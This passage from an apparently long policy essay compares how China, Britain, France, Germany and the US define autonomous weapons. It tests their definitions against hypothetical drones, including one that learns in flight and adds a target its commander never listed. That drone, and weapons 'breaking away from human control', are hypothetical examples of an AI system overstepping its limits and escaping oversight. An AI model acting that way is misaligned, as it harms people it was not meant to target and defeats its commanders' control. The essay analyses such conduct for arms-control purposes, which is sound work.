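The comparison with blinding lasers is the best argument for so narrow a ban. The 1995 protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover the many lasers that armies use for aiming and measuring distance, and this made it easier to accept. But a commander might want a laser that blinds enemy soldiers. It is harder to imagine an army wanting a weapon that it cannot stop, that attacks without regard to the target and that develops in unexpected ways,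 so states would give up little by renouncing it.

### What the evolution criterion measures

Of the five traits, evolution is the closest to a requirement to depart from human goals. It requires the growth of the weapon's "functions and capabilities" to exceed expectations, but it doesn't mention goals.

A weapon can therefore meet China's evolution criterion and still serve its assigned goal. Suppose a radar-hunting drone can at first find only radars that are transmitting. After some hours over the battlefield, it learns to find silent ones from the tracks their supply trucks leave in the mud, which nobody at the manufacturer thought possible. It still attacks only the type of radar on its list, and its commander approves of the new ability.

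A weapon can also depart from its goal without evolving, as when a faulty sensor causes the missile to hit the wrong ship. The criterion may not even cover the drone that changes its target list. If the drone's software could already recognise radars at launch, and learning only led it to treat them as targets, its capabilities stayed the same. The criterion would then apply only if attacking a new type of target counts as a new function. It probably does, but a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't.

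The phrase "human expectations" does not specify which humans count. The engineers who wrote the learning software may expect it to pick up new targets, while the commander who launches the drone does not. If the engineers' expectations count, a manufacturer could get around the criterion by warning in the manual that the drone may acquire new types of target, since the acquisition would then be expected. If the commander's expectations count, whether the ban covers a drone could depend on how well the officer launching it was briefed, because a well-briefed officer would expect the new targets.

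A state also has to know whether a weapon is prohibited before anyone uses it, so its reviewers would have to predict that the weapon will behave unexpectedly. They could do so only in general terms, by finding that nobody can say reliably what the limits of the weapon's learning will be. That test would be more practical than comparing the weapon's behaviour with expectations. China seems to have recognised the difficulty, because it encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution" but not on the other three traits.

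Elsewhere in the paper, China treats autonomy as a way of serving human goals. According to paragraph 7, the main purpose of autonomy is to make a weapon less dependent on people and outside resources, and better able to adapt and survive, so that it can carry out the missions "assigned by human beings". A perfectly obedient weapon can have a great deal of this operational autonomy.

The evolution criterion may still be aimed at disobedience. The 2018 position paper, as Kania quotes it, recommended human-machine interaction to prevent indiscriminate killing caused by "breakaway from human control". If China meant to ban weapons that break away, the criterion is an indirect way to do it. It would count against the drone that learned to read truck tracks, even though that drone never broke away from human control.

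### Acceptable weapons and national measures

Under paragraph 13, an acceptable weapon may have a high degree of autonomy but is "always under human control". People can use it in a secure, reliable and manageable way and can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. "Autonomy" therefore means something different here than in the list of five traits, where it requires the absence of control.

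Obedience alone doesn't satisfy these conditions. With a radio link, the obedient drone could meet them if it attacked only a military radar, but it would fail them if its commander sent it against a hospital, even though it would still be under control and could be suspended.

China wanted states to sort autonomous weapons into two categories, acceptable and unacceptable, but under its own criteria some weapons fit neither. The obedient drone without a radio link isn't unacceptable by the five-trait test, since it neither kills regardless of target nor evolves. But it isn't acceptable under paragraph 13 either, because nobody can suspend it. The frozen drone that kills everything that moves also fits neither category.

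In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US military academy, Gerald Mako reads China's paper as allowing any weapon that lacks one of the five traits to be autonomous as long as humans have "appropriate" involvement. On his account, this means in practice that a person supervises the weapon and need not approve each attack. Mako's reading fits the proposed ban, which covers only weapons with all five traits, better than the alternative of treating every weapon that fails paragraph 13 as unacceptable, even if it lacks some of the traits. That alternative would make China's position one of the stricter ones at the GGE, but it would also make the five traits redundant.

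China supports "tiered and categorized regulation" of acceptable weapons, but each country decides what measures to adopt and how to carry them out. China also asks states to restrain their own research and development, to involve humans throughout a weapon's life cycle, and to train the people who develop and use it. Internationally, it suggests exchanges of experience and ethical norms, but no binding limits.

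The obedient drone is therefore subject only to existing international law and the rules its own government chooses to adopt. China itself objected in 2016 that national weapons reviews differ from state to state and bind nobody, which is a reason to doubt this arrangement. The Lieber Institute article adds that China, as a party to Additional Protocol I, must review its new weapons but reveals very little about how it does so. Mako considers this much the same as the practice of other major powers. Outsiders would have no way to check how strict China's measures for acceptable weapons were.

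### Criticism and the delegates' reply

Critics object that almost no weapon has all five traits, and that this suits a state developing autonomous weapons. Kania made both objections to the 2018 version. She pointed out that a weapon would not be a LAWS if it had a failsafe for shutting it down after a malfunction, or if it could tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. A ban on such terms could be symbolic and could implicitly legitimise everything outside it. She also found a much broader concept in the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary, which describes an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The obedient drone might well fit that description.

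Mako makes a similar criticism of the 2022 version. He calls the requirement for all five traits at once a "remarkably narrow line" that requires China to give up little, since many of the capabilities China is developing fall outside it. Using some of the excluded weapons could still violate the law of war, for instance if they failed to distinguish civilians from combatants in cluttered surroundings.

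Chinese delegates to the GGE have told researchers in interviews that they don't consider the definition narrow. They think technology is advancing so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

Events have partly supported the delegates' reply. In August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the GGE of increasing reports of autonomous weapons in use or under test on the battlefield, including systems able to detect and kill people autonomously, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But the reply concerns only the absence of human oversight. It doesn't explain why states should ban a weapon without oversight only if it is also impossible to stop, indifferent to its targets and able to develop beyond expectations. Armies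 have good military reasons to want weapons that need no operator, but equally good reasons to avoid those other three traits. A prediction that weapons without operators will become common therefore gives little reason to expect one with all five traits.

China's motive is harder to establish than the effect. Kania thought that China might be keeping its own options open while putting pressure on militaries in democracies, where public opinion on such weapons matters more. She connected this with the Chinese military's idea of "legal warfare", the use of law to gain an advantage over an adversary. But she also thought that the Chinese military was unlikely to release weapons it could not control, because its command culture is highly centralised and it hesitates to give even its own officers much freedom. The government might sincerely fear evolving weapons and also find it convenient to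 ban nothing else. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of the relationship between humans and these machines, which fits a mixture of motives better than a single one.

### China's position in 2025 and 2026

China kept the five-trait threshold unchanged in its contributions through the GGE's 2025 sessions, according to the Lieber Institute article, and Mako saw no shift by early 2026. The traits do not appear in every Chinese document of the period, though. In its October 2025 *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", which would require consensus on a working characterisation and on scope. The following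 month, China abstained when 156 states at the UN General Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution calling for the elements of an instrument to be completed.

At the end of November, China submitted a general *Working paper* (2025) to the CCW's parties that included a paragraph on autonomous weapons. It offered no definition and listed none of the five traits. It referred to two of China's earlier position papers on AI, one on military uses and one on ethics, but did not mention the 2022 working paper.

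China made its most detailed recent statement on scope on 31 August 2026, when the GGE discussed paragraph 25 of its draft report, the characterisation of LAWS. China warned that too narrow a scope would create loopholes and that too broad a scope would hold back future technology. It accepted the general structure and proposed two changes. The Chinese delegate did not mention evolution in that statement.

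The first was to delete a sentence under which a weapon can be a LAWS even if a human has programmed it with a set of potential targets. China called the sentence vague and feared that it would cover ordinary missiles. Deleting it could have greatly affected whether the obedient drone, which hunts only what a human put on its list, counted as a LAWS. A state could argue that writing the list was a human intervention and that the drone was therefore not a LAWS. That argument would be weaker for the list-changing drone, because no human had listed the radar it destroyed. The change might have moved the scope term somewhat closer to a test of whether a weapon departs from human goals, although China gave no sign of intending this.

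The second change would have specified that LAWS are weapons designed to kill people and capable of doing so. In 2022 China had described lethality in terms of the weapon's payload, and both radar-hunting drones carry one. If the purpose of the design determines whether a weapon is a LAWS, a state could argue that neither drone qualifies, since their makers built them to destroy equipment. The chair resisted both proposals. According to the United Nations transcript, he warned that removing parts of the paragraph would "tear apart the text" and was hesitant about the words "designed to".

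According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, China nevertheless welcomed the GGE's final report and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate for the next stage. Its acceptance of the report's broad characterisation doesn't commit it to a broad ban, because it can treat the obedient drone as a LAWS and still propose that states prohibit only weapons with all five traits.

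## British, French and German tests: understanding intent, rewriting the mission, self-awareness

Like China, the United Kingdom, France and Germany have each reserved the strongest sense of "autonomous" for machines that can do more than find and strike a target unaided. The British test required a machine to understand its commander's intent and work out how to achieve it. The French test is nearly the opposite, since it depends on whether a weapon can set its own objectives or rewrite its mission, and it is probably the clearest official test of departure from human goals. The German test required a machine to learn and develop self-awareness.

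### The British definition

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a discussion paper on military drones, distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to its sensors by following a "pre-defined set of rules", so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and what it perceives to "bring about a desired state", and it can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

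The swarm guarding a bridge receives its orders as its commander's intent. The "desired state" is presumably the one the commander desires, since the definition gives no other source of goals. Falcone and Castelfranchi would call this planning autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to someone else's goal.

A machine that passed the British test would serve its commanders exceptionally well. For example, a drone that passed would fly home if its own side had captured the hill where its target stood. The list-changing drone fails the test because its software can learn to treat radars as targets without understanding anybody's intent.

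The obedient drone fails too, because the test sets a high cognitive standard. According to the 2011 paper, autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware", respond at least as well as a crewed aircraft, and need a human level of situational understanding. The ministry concluded that no aircraft in service or development qualified. It expected manufacturers to call machines with very complex rules autonomous, but wanted to class them as automated if someone could show that they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding. Even an aircraft that flew its whole mission without human intervention would only be "fully automated".

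Many modern systems fit neither category well. Nobody wrote the recognition rules for a drone that recognises radars with a neural network, and nobody can reliably predict its output on unfamiliar images. The drone is therefore a doubtful case of automation, but it also falls far short of human understanding.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) kept the definition and stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". The ministry added that such weapons did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". It also doubted that commanders or politicians would want weapons that limited human decision-making, and said the UK needed more automation instead.

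British doctrine did regulate automated weapons. They had to pass the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a person always had to set their parameters, and their operation had to remain under human control. The ministry also conceded that predictability tends to fall as missions and surroundings become more complex, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that an automated system is predictable because its rules are known. It reasoned that on long missions in complex conditions, whoever was legally responsible would have to supervise throughout, and this implied a two-way data link. The obedient drone has no radio link, so on such a mission it would have fallen short of British requirements even though it counted as merely automated under the British definition.

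The definition therefore set out which weapons the UK promised not to build, and other rules covered other weapons. Using the same definition to set the scope of an international agreement would have done more harm, because the agreement's duties would have applied only to machines with human-level understanding.

### Parliament's objection and the ministry's refusal to define

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and asked the government to bring it into line within eight months. *Lords AI committee*, a commentary by the campaign group Article 36, quotes the committee's fear of an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". If ministers take autonomy to mean something no machine can do, the armed forces can keep acquiring weapons that select and attack targets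 without adequate human control and never break the promise. The committee also thought the definition made it harder for the UK to influence the UN talks, and it proposed a panel of military and AI experts to write a new one.

The UK Ministry of Defence had acknowledged in its 2017 doctrine that its definition differed from those of other states, as Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* noted at the time. In a written answer after the Lords report, the ministry correctly pointed out that the GGE had not yet agreed on a definition or a set of characteristics. But the committee had asked for a definition "the same, or similar" to those used elsewhere. The American and ICRC definitions already resembled each other, and neither required the machine to understand anything.

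The ministry then moved away from its old wording without adopting a new one. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) found "some welcome flexibility" in a ministry paper on teams of humans and machines, and credited this to pressure from campaigners and members of parliament. The ministry later withdrew the 2017 doctrine, and its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* page names *UK Air Power*, the general air doctrine of 2022, as the successor. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, urged a second Lords committee to keep "higher level intent" out of any future definition, because machines might never meet that standard and many other states did not use it.

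That second committee studied AI in weapon systems. Its 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, recommended an operational definition of autonomous weapons, because the UK no longer had one. The government refused, and its reasons appear in Parliament's official record of the Lords debate of 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). The ministry argued that such terms "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". It added that an "overly narrow definition could become quickly outdated" and could hinder the international talks.

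The worry about narrowness fits the ministry's own earlier definition quite well, but it is a reason to adopt a broad definition or one that the government can revise. The committee had said that even a provisional definition would help, and Lord Lisvane, its chair, believed that a future-proof one was possible. Lord Browne of Ladyton compared regulating without a definition to making a suit for a man "whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy". He also recalled a warning from Professor Taddeo, a committee witness, that loose definitions let unscrupulous states develop autonomous weapons without ever describing them as such.

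Browne understood that the government was using NATO's definition of "autonomous", and complained that it left the words "desired", "goals", "unpredictable" and "parameters" undefined. The NATO definition concerns systems that pursue desired goals within set parameters, so it fits the obedient drone better than the one that changes its list. Everyday British usage has moved the same way. The *RAF Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* calls a planned family of uncrewed aircraft "autonomous", which under the 2017 doctrine would have implied that they could understand their commander's intent.

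In its reply to the 2023 report, the government accepted that humans must keep meaningful control throughout a weapon's life, but it considered existing humanitarian law sufficient and did not commit to a new instrument. The best evidence of its position in 2026 is indirect. That September, the UK could have blocked the GGE's final report, which characterises autonomous weapons by what they can do, but let it pass. This is weaker than endorsing the report, but the UK evidently no longer insists that a weapon must understand intent to count as autonomous.

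### The French distinction between full and partial autonomy

France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021), a paper for the GGE, divided lethal autonomous weapons into two groups. "Fully" autonomous weapons can act without any human supervision or dependence on a chain of command, because they set their own objectives or because they alter their "mission framework" or original programme "without any human validation". "Partially" autonomous weapons make their own decisions in critical functions, such as identifying and engaging targets, but military commanders assign their tasks within a specific framework.

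Setting one's own objectives is goal autonomy. Changing the mission framework without approval is goal departure, because the framework contains the limits set by a responsible human. The list-changing drone makes such a change when it adds a radar to its list, so it is fully autonomous, while the obedient drone is partially autonomous.

This wording would be easier to apply than China's evolution criterion. It concerns what a weapon is *capable* of, so reviewers can check before anyone uses the drone whether its software can alter the target list, without having to predict surprising behavior. Whether someone performed the validation is also a question of fact, and validation can leave a record, whereas China's criterion depends on what unspecified people expected.

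France's test still doesn't exactly match goal departure. A drone that learns to correct for a worn propeller may modify its initial programme without anyone approving each correction. Read literally, France's wording might ban this drone, although its target never changes. France could answer that a modification counts only if it is how the weapon escapes supervision and command, which a steering correction is not. The test also doesn't cover a missile that hits the wrong ship because of a faulty sensor, since that missile sets no objective and changes no programme.

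The phrase "without any human validation" also lets a manufacturer argue that by validating the learning method before delivery, its engineers validated everything the drone might later learn. If France wants a commander to approve each change to the target list, it should require that explicitly.

France used its test to decide what to prohibit. Under its proposal, states would commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous weapons, which is broader than the ban on use alone that China proposed in 2018. For partially autonomous weapons, states would adopt national measures, including legal reviews, testing, safeguards against failure and misuse, training, and a clear chain of responsibility. Humans would always define the rules of engagement and the mission. Users of the obedient drone would therefore have duties, although each state would choose its own measures, as under China's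 proposal.

France's proposal to exclude "automated systems" from the framework could weaken this arrangement, because France did not define the term. If it meant what it meant in British doctrine, the obedient drone, with its fixed software, would be exempt from the whole framework. France probably meant simpler devices, since its lower tier expressly includes weapons that make decisions about engagement, but a treaty would have to define the term.

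Three years later France's *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, included an annex based on a joint paper with Germany and five other European states. The annex covers weapons that, once activated, can "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets" without further human intervention. It keeps the wording about objectives and mission frameworks only to define one of four prohibited kinds of weapon. The other three are weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, weapons whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate and control as the law requires, and weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. A perfectly obedient weapon could belong to any of these three. For autonomous weapons that remain lawful, the annex calls for states to control or limit the types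 of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation.

In the main text of the same submission, France added that humans must be able to approve any substantial change to a mission's parameters. France thus used much the same idea in a prohibition and in an operating requirement, but not in the basic term defining which weapons are covered. By November 2024, France (2024) described fully autonomous weapons more simply, as systems acting outside any form of human subordination, and held that other weapons with autonomous functions did not need to be banned.

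France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the defence ministry, included a similar test in its definition of LAWS. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, the committee reserved the term for weapons programmed to be able to change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, particularly the rules for engaging targets. The essay calls this narrow scope the most important aspect of the definition and notes that such weapons did not yet exist. The committee discussed weapons with partial autonomy under a separate name.

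The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* also gives a good reason for caution about the idea of self-made rules. People define the software's rules, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". The list-changing drone disobeys its commander by doing what its programmers made possible. Whether it has departed from human goals depends on whether a treaty refers to the commander's goals or the programmers'.

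### Germany's requirement of self-awareness

In April 2018 Germany told the GGE that it rejected weapons that were designed primarily to harm people and could perceive, reason, decide, act, evaluate and learn completely independently of humans. It called the ability to learn and develop self-awareness "an indispensable attribute" of autonomy. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (Altmann 2019), written testimony to the German parliament, compares this with a 2014 defence ministry definition that the ministry still considered valid in October 2019. That definition required learning but not self-awareness. The ministry contrasted autonomous weapons with highly automated ones, which work from fixed rules and do not define their own tasks and goals.

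Germany's 2018 statement refers to systems that learn and so redefine their goals "and/or develop new strategies". A machine that only found better ways to carry out its orders could therefore qualify as autonomous, provided it was also self-aware.

It is hard to know what Germany meant by "self-awareness". Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, offers two German translations, one closer to experience of oneself and the other to self-consciousness, and expects AI to lack self-awareness in the proper sense for a long time. Yet the ministry's 2014 definition required a weapon to perceive its own "inner state", which the tyre-fitting robot does whenever it checks its battery. The requirement is trivial if self-awareness means only this. If it means consciousness, reviewers have no agreed way to test for it, and the definition may not cover any weapon.

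Altmann also objected that the restriction to weapons aimed at people leaves out those aimed at objects, even objects with people inside. His other objection was that states could, within five to ten years, field many weapons that select and attack targets without learning or being self-aware. He considered banning these the priority, because they would endanger compliance with the law of war, speed up an arms race and make crises more dangerous. The reports that Stop Killer Robots described to the GGE in August 2026 suggest he was right about the timing.

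Germany's definition also made its strong public statements less demanding than they sounded. In 2018 its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, asked the UN General Assembly to help outlaw fully autonomous weapons before it was too late, but by October 2019 Germany had not joined the thirty states that wanted a binding ban. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020), the legal scholar Lorenz Rubner observed that all the governments at the UN's Group of Governmental Experts condemned lethal autonomous weapons systems, each under its own definition.

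Germany seems to have abandoned the self-awareness test in the UN talks. SWP (2022), a German foreign-policy institute, reported that Germany supported the French definition of 2021. The joint paper of March 2024, which Germany co-sponsored, covers weapons that can select and attack targets unaided, and does not mention self-awareness in its scope term or its prohibitions. In November of that year, Germany's *Working Paper* (2024) referred simply to "autonomous functions in weapons systems". These documents do not formally withdraw the 2018 statement, but the 2018 and 2024 scopes are incompatible, because only the 2024 scope includes a radar-hunting drone without self-awareness.

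### The three tests on the same cases

The table applies the British definition of 2011 and 2017, the French distinction of 2021 and the German statement of 2018.

| Case | British test | French test | German test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Automated | Probably excluded as automated | Not autonomous |
| Radar-hunting munition | Automated | Partially autonomous, unless "automated" includes fixed software | Not autonomous: it neither learns nor targets people |
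| Swarm with commander's intent | Autonomous if it really understands the order, otherwise automated | Partially autonomous while it keeps to the order | Not autonomous: it does not learn, and its targets are vehicles |
| Drone that learns in flight | Not autonomous: learning is not understanding | Fully autonomous | Not autonomous: it learns, but it targets radars and lacks self-awareness |
| Software agent | Arguably understands intent, but is not a weapon | Outside the framework, and keeps to its task anyway | Not a weapon |

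The swarm comes closest to passing the British test because it interprets and follows its commander's wishes, while the learning drone passes the French test because it ignores its commander's limits. A diplomat who promised in 2018 that their country would never build "fully autonomous weapons" could therefore have been renouncing either machine, depending on which test the country used. Under the German test, the promise would have covered neither.

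The radar-hunting munition does not count as a fully autonomous weapon under the British, French or German test. Only France's proposal put it in a lower tier that carries duties. That tier matters more than how high the threshold for full autonomy is set, because with it France could limit its ban to disobedient weapons and still regulate obedient ones.

### Phalanx and the case for a high threshold

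High thresholds have a serious justification. A definition based on selecting and engaging targets covers Phalanx, an automatic gun on many British warships, and a ban on everything under that definition would leave ships and their crews more exposed. Guns of this type entered service in the 1980s. In automatic mode, Phalanx detects incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for a human, who would often be too slow. The UK Ministry of Defence argued that this lack of time can make it easier to show that such a weapon complies with the law. Phalanx and its land-based version engage only incoming fire, within very limited parameters. In the 2024 debate, Lord Hamilton of Epsom said he would be surprised if the Royal Navy was not using the automatic mode in the Red Sea against the threat of Houthi missiles.

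A high threshold avoids this problem and focuses attention on what is new. France prohibits weapons that rewrite their missions because nobody could be sure that they would keep complying with humanitarian law. Its argument is strong, because nobody has judged whether it is lawful to attack a target that the weapon adds later, a problem that does not arise with Phalanx. France also wanted to avoid hampering technology that might better protect soldiers or reduce harm to civilians.

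But states can protect defensive guns more precisely by naming them as exceptions. Altmann, who prefers a definition based on selecting and attacking targets, accepts that a ban built on it would have to exempt short-range defensive systems with an automatic mode. Campaigners seem willing to do the same. Hamilton recalled that when the Lords committee asked Stop Killer Robots about Phalanx, the group's representatives replied that their proposals did not apply to it. A named exception can be limited to guns that shoot down missiles, whereas requiring self-awareness also exempts a drone that hunts soldiers. However, states have to negotiate each exception, and every government will want its own weapons exempted.

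A high threshold is also open to Taddeo and Blanchard's objection that a state gives up nothing by renouncing imaginary weapons. Article 36 compared the British standard to "unicorns on rainbows". The ministry had invited the comparison by saying, alongside its promise, that such weapons might never exist. A ban on future weapons can still be useful, as the protocol on blinding lasers suggests, but only if someone might otherwise build them. The French test does better on this point than the German one, because a drone can change its target list without being conscious if its software keeps learning and it has permission to act on what it learns.

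The British standard also looks easier to meet now than it did in 2017. A software agent that spends days rewriting a program from a general instruction must work out what its user wants, and many people would call that understanding intent, though hardly human-level situational understanding. If engineers put similar software in charge of the swarm at the bridge, ministers who had kept the old definition would have to decide whether their promise applied. The case that the UK had promised not to build the swarm would grow stronger as the swarm got better at understanding and carrying out its orders.

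## The American definition and its concern with unintended engagements

American policy counts the Phalanx gun as an autonomous weapon but exempts it from the most demanding review that such weapons face. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, a standing order that the US Defense Department first issued in 2012. The latest publicly known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In the official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) described the core of the policy as unchanged.

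### Three classes of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does.

- An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets unaided once someone has activated it.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but its operators can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still track them, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact.

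The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role and not on how sophisticated the machine is. None of them mentions learning, goals the machine sets for itself or going beyond orders.

Human intention does affect how a weapon is classified, because an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to attack only what an operator selected. Some weapons fit both descriptions. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, is also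 hard to classify. Its manufacturer says that a human operator performs its precision strikes, yet some analysts called it fully autonomous after its reported use in Libya without a data link. The manufacturer disputes this.

The directive regulates changes in how such weapons are used. Commanders may not employ or modify a weapon in a way that removes it from its exempt category without senior officials' approval. This rule is sensible, but it means that the only difference between a semi-autonomous weapon and an autonomous one can be an army's procedures, and sometimes one software setting.

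### Who selected the radar?

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", which the directive illustrates with examples such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. The directive expressly excludes a general class of targets, even one limited to a single model of tank or aircraft.

Under this definition, the obedient drone is autonomous, because its commander has chosen only a type of radar and the drone selects the individual one. If reconnaissance had found a particular radar and the commander had sent the drone to attack it, the same drone on the same flight would have been semi-autonomous.

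Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, illustrates this contrast with two weapons. The American HARM missile homes in on radar emissions. When a crew fires it at a radar they have already identified, the missile improves its own aim but doesn't choose between candidates. The Israeli Harpy flies to a search area, compares the emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks any match without asking a person for approval. Sari holds that the Harpy does select targets. Both weapons recognise radars by their signals, so the difference lies in how much a person had decided before launch. A homing missile can also select targets if its users widen the release settings until its seeker can pick any member of a class within an area.

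Sari argues more broadly that selection is a process rather than a single choice. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, political leaders approve sets of targets, staff investigate candidates, a formal review checks that each is lawful, commanders rank the approved ones, and whoever attacks must confirm the target's identity. Each step narrows the pool of possible targets. When an army launches a Harpy, people have already chosen the category of target and written the profile, and the weapon performs the last few steps. Human and machine each do part of the selection, so it is misleading to ask which of them selected the target. Sari would prefer definitions to focus on how the operator and the system divide the work.

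The American directive does this roughly, by distinguishing weapons according to who picked the individual target or group. The GGE's 2026 wording similarly excludes weapons whose users determine the specific target or group.

The directive doesn't deal well with groups that change after someone has selected them. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones can tell those tanks from others, they can hunt them one by one and still be attacking the group that the operator selected. But if they can only recognise the model of tank, they are now searching for a type of target, and the mission has changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous on the way. The drones may follow the brigade's wishes equally closely in both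 cases.

### Duties and exemptions

Most of the same requirements apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed forces must test them in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Lawyers must review them. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or obtain further input from an operator. The obedient drone has no radio link, so it would need some way to break off by itself, such as a timer.

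Autonomous weapons must also pass a *senior review*. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The vice chairman, one of those under secretaries and a third under secretary must then approve it before the military fields it. Among other things, the reviewers check that how the weapon selects targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

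Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons without any mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against equipment;
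- autonomous weapons that use neither lethal nor physical force, and only against equipment.

Phalanx is exempt when it defends a crewed ship against missiles under an operator's supervision, but it still has to meet the other requirements. Neither radar-hunting drone qualifies for an exemption, because nobody supervises the drones after launch and they attack with explosives.

Some machines are outside the directive altogether, including mines, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities.

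| Case | Class | Senior review | What counts as unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No | Not applicable |
| Radar-hunting munition | Autonomous, because its list names a type | Yes | Hitting something other than a listed radar, or hitting one after the commander's purpose has lapsed |
| Swarm with commander's intent | Autonomous, because "enemy vehicles" is a class | Yes | A strike in the village |
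| Drone that learns in flight | Autonomous | Yes | The strike on the radar it added |
| Software agent | Outside the directive, as it is not a weapon | No | Not applicable |

The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover the software agent even if the agent's user told it to break into an enemy's network.

The senior review's practical effect is hard to judge. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Defense Department spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual systems. The department may have had no weapon that needed the review, or it may have kept weapons in the semi-autonomous class through its rules on their use, as Just Security reports that militaries do. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military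 need, but a law for the 2026 budget year now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

### When an attack is unintended

The directive deals with departure from human goals in its purpose, which is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to *unintended engagements*. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of American operations, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

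This test is clearer than China's "human expectations" because it specifies whose intentions count. The commander of the list-changing drone intended it to attack fuel trucks, so its attack on the radar was unintended. The time and area limits refer to the intentions of the weapon's own commander and operator, so it would be odd to judge its targets by the intentions of another American commander who may have wanted the enemy radar destroyed.

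The directive defines a *failure* as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". Possible causes include coding errors, jamming, decoys, hacking, human error and surprises on the battlefield. A missile that hits the wrong ship is a clear example.

An attack can be unintended even if the weapon does exactly what its software tells it to do. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a 2018 United States paper for the GGE, gives the example of a ceasefire that the parties negotiate after a commander has authorised an attack. The target is still the authorised one, but the commander no longer wants it hit. If the obedient drone is already in the air when the ceasefire is agreed, it will carry out its order and defeat its commander's purpose. Falcone and Castelfranchi would call this literal help. The American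 requirement that a weapon finish an engagement within an intended period or break it off is meant to limit such cases.

The directive classifies the list-changing drone and the obedient one identically, but its requirements are much harder to meet for the list-changing drone. After initial testing, any further changes to a system must be appropriately tested, and the department's testing director can require tests of each new operating state. The Congressional Research Service reads this as covering changes that result from machine learning. A drone that adds a target in flight and destroys it minutes later leaves no time for such tests. A modified version of an approved weapon also needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms or intended targets put it outside the earlier approval. The reviewers could in theory approve a range of possible learning beforehand, but they would have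 to be confident that the commander would want every target within that range.

The 2012 directive, as the United States quoted it in 2018, paired unintended engagements with "loss of control of the system". The matching passages of the 2023 text refer to interference by unauthorised parties. The new wording may make the old meaning explicit rather than narrow it, because the American paper gave unauthorised people trying to fire the weapon as an example of loss of control. A weapon that escapes its operators' control without outside interference would still be a failure.

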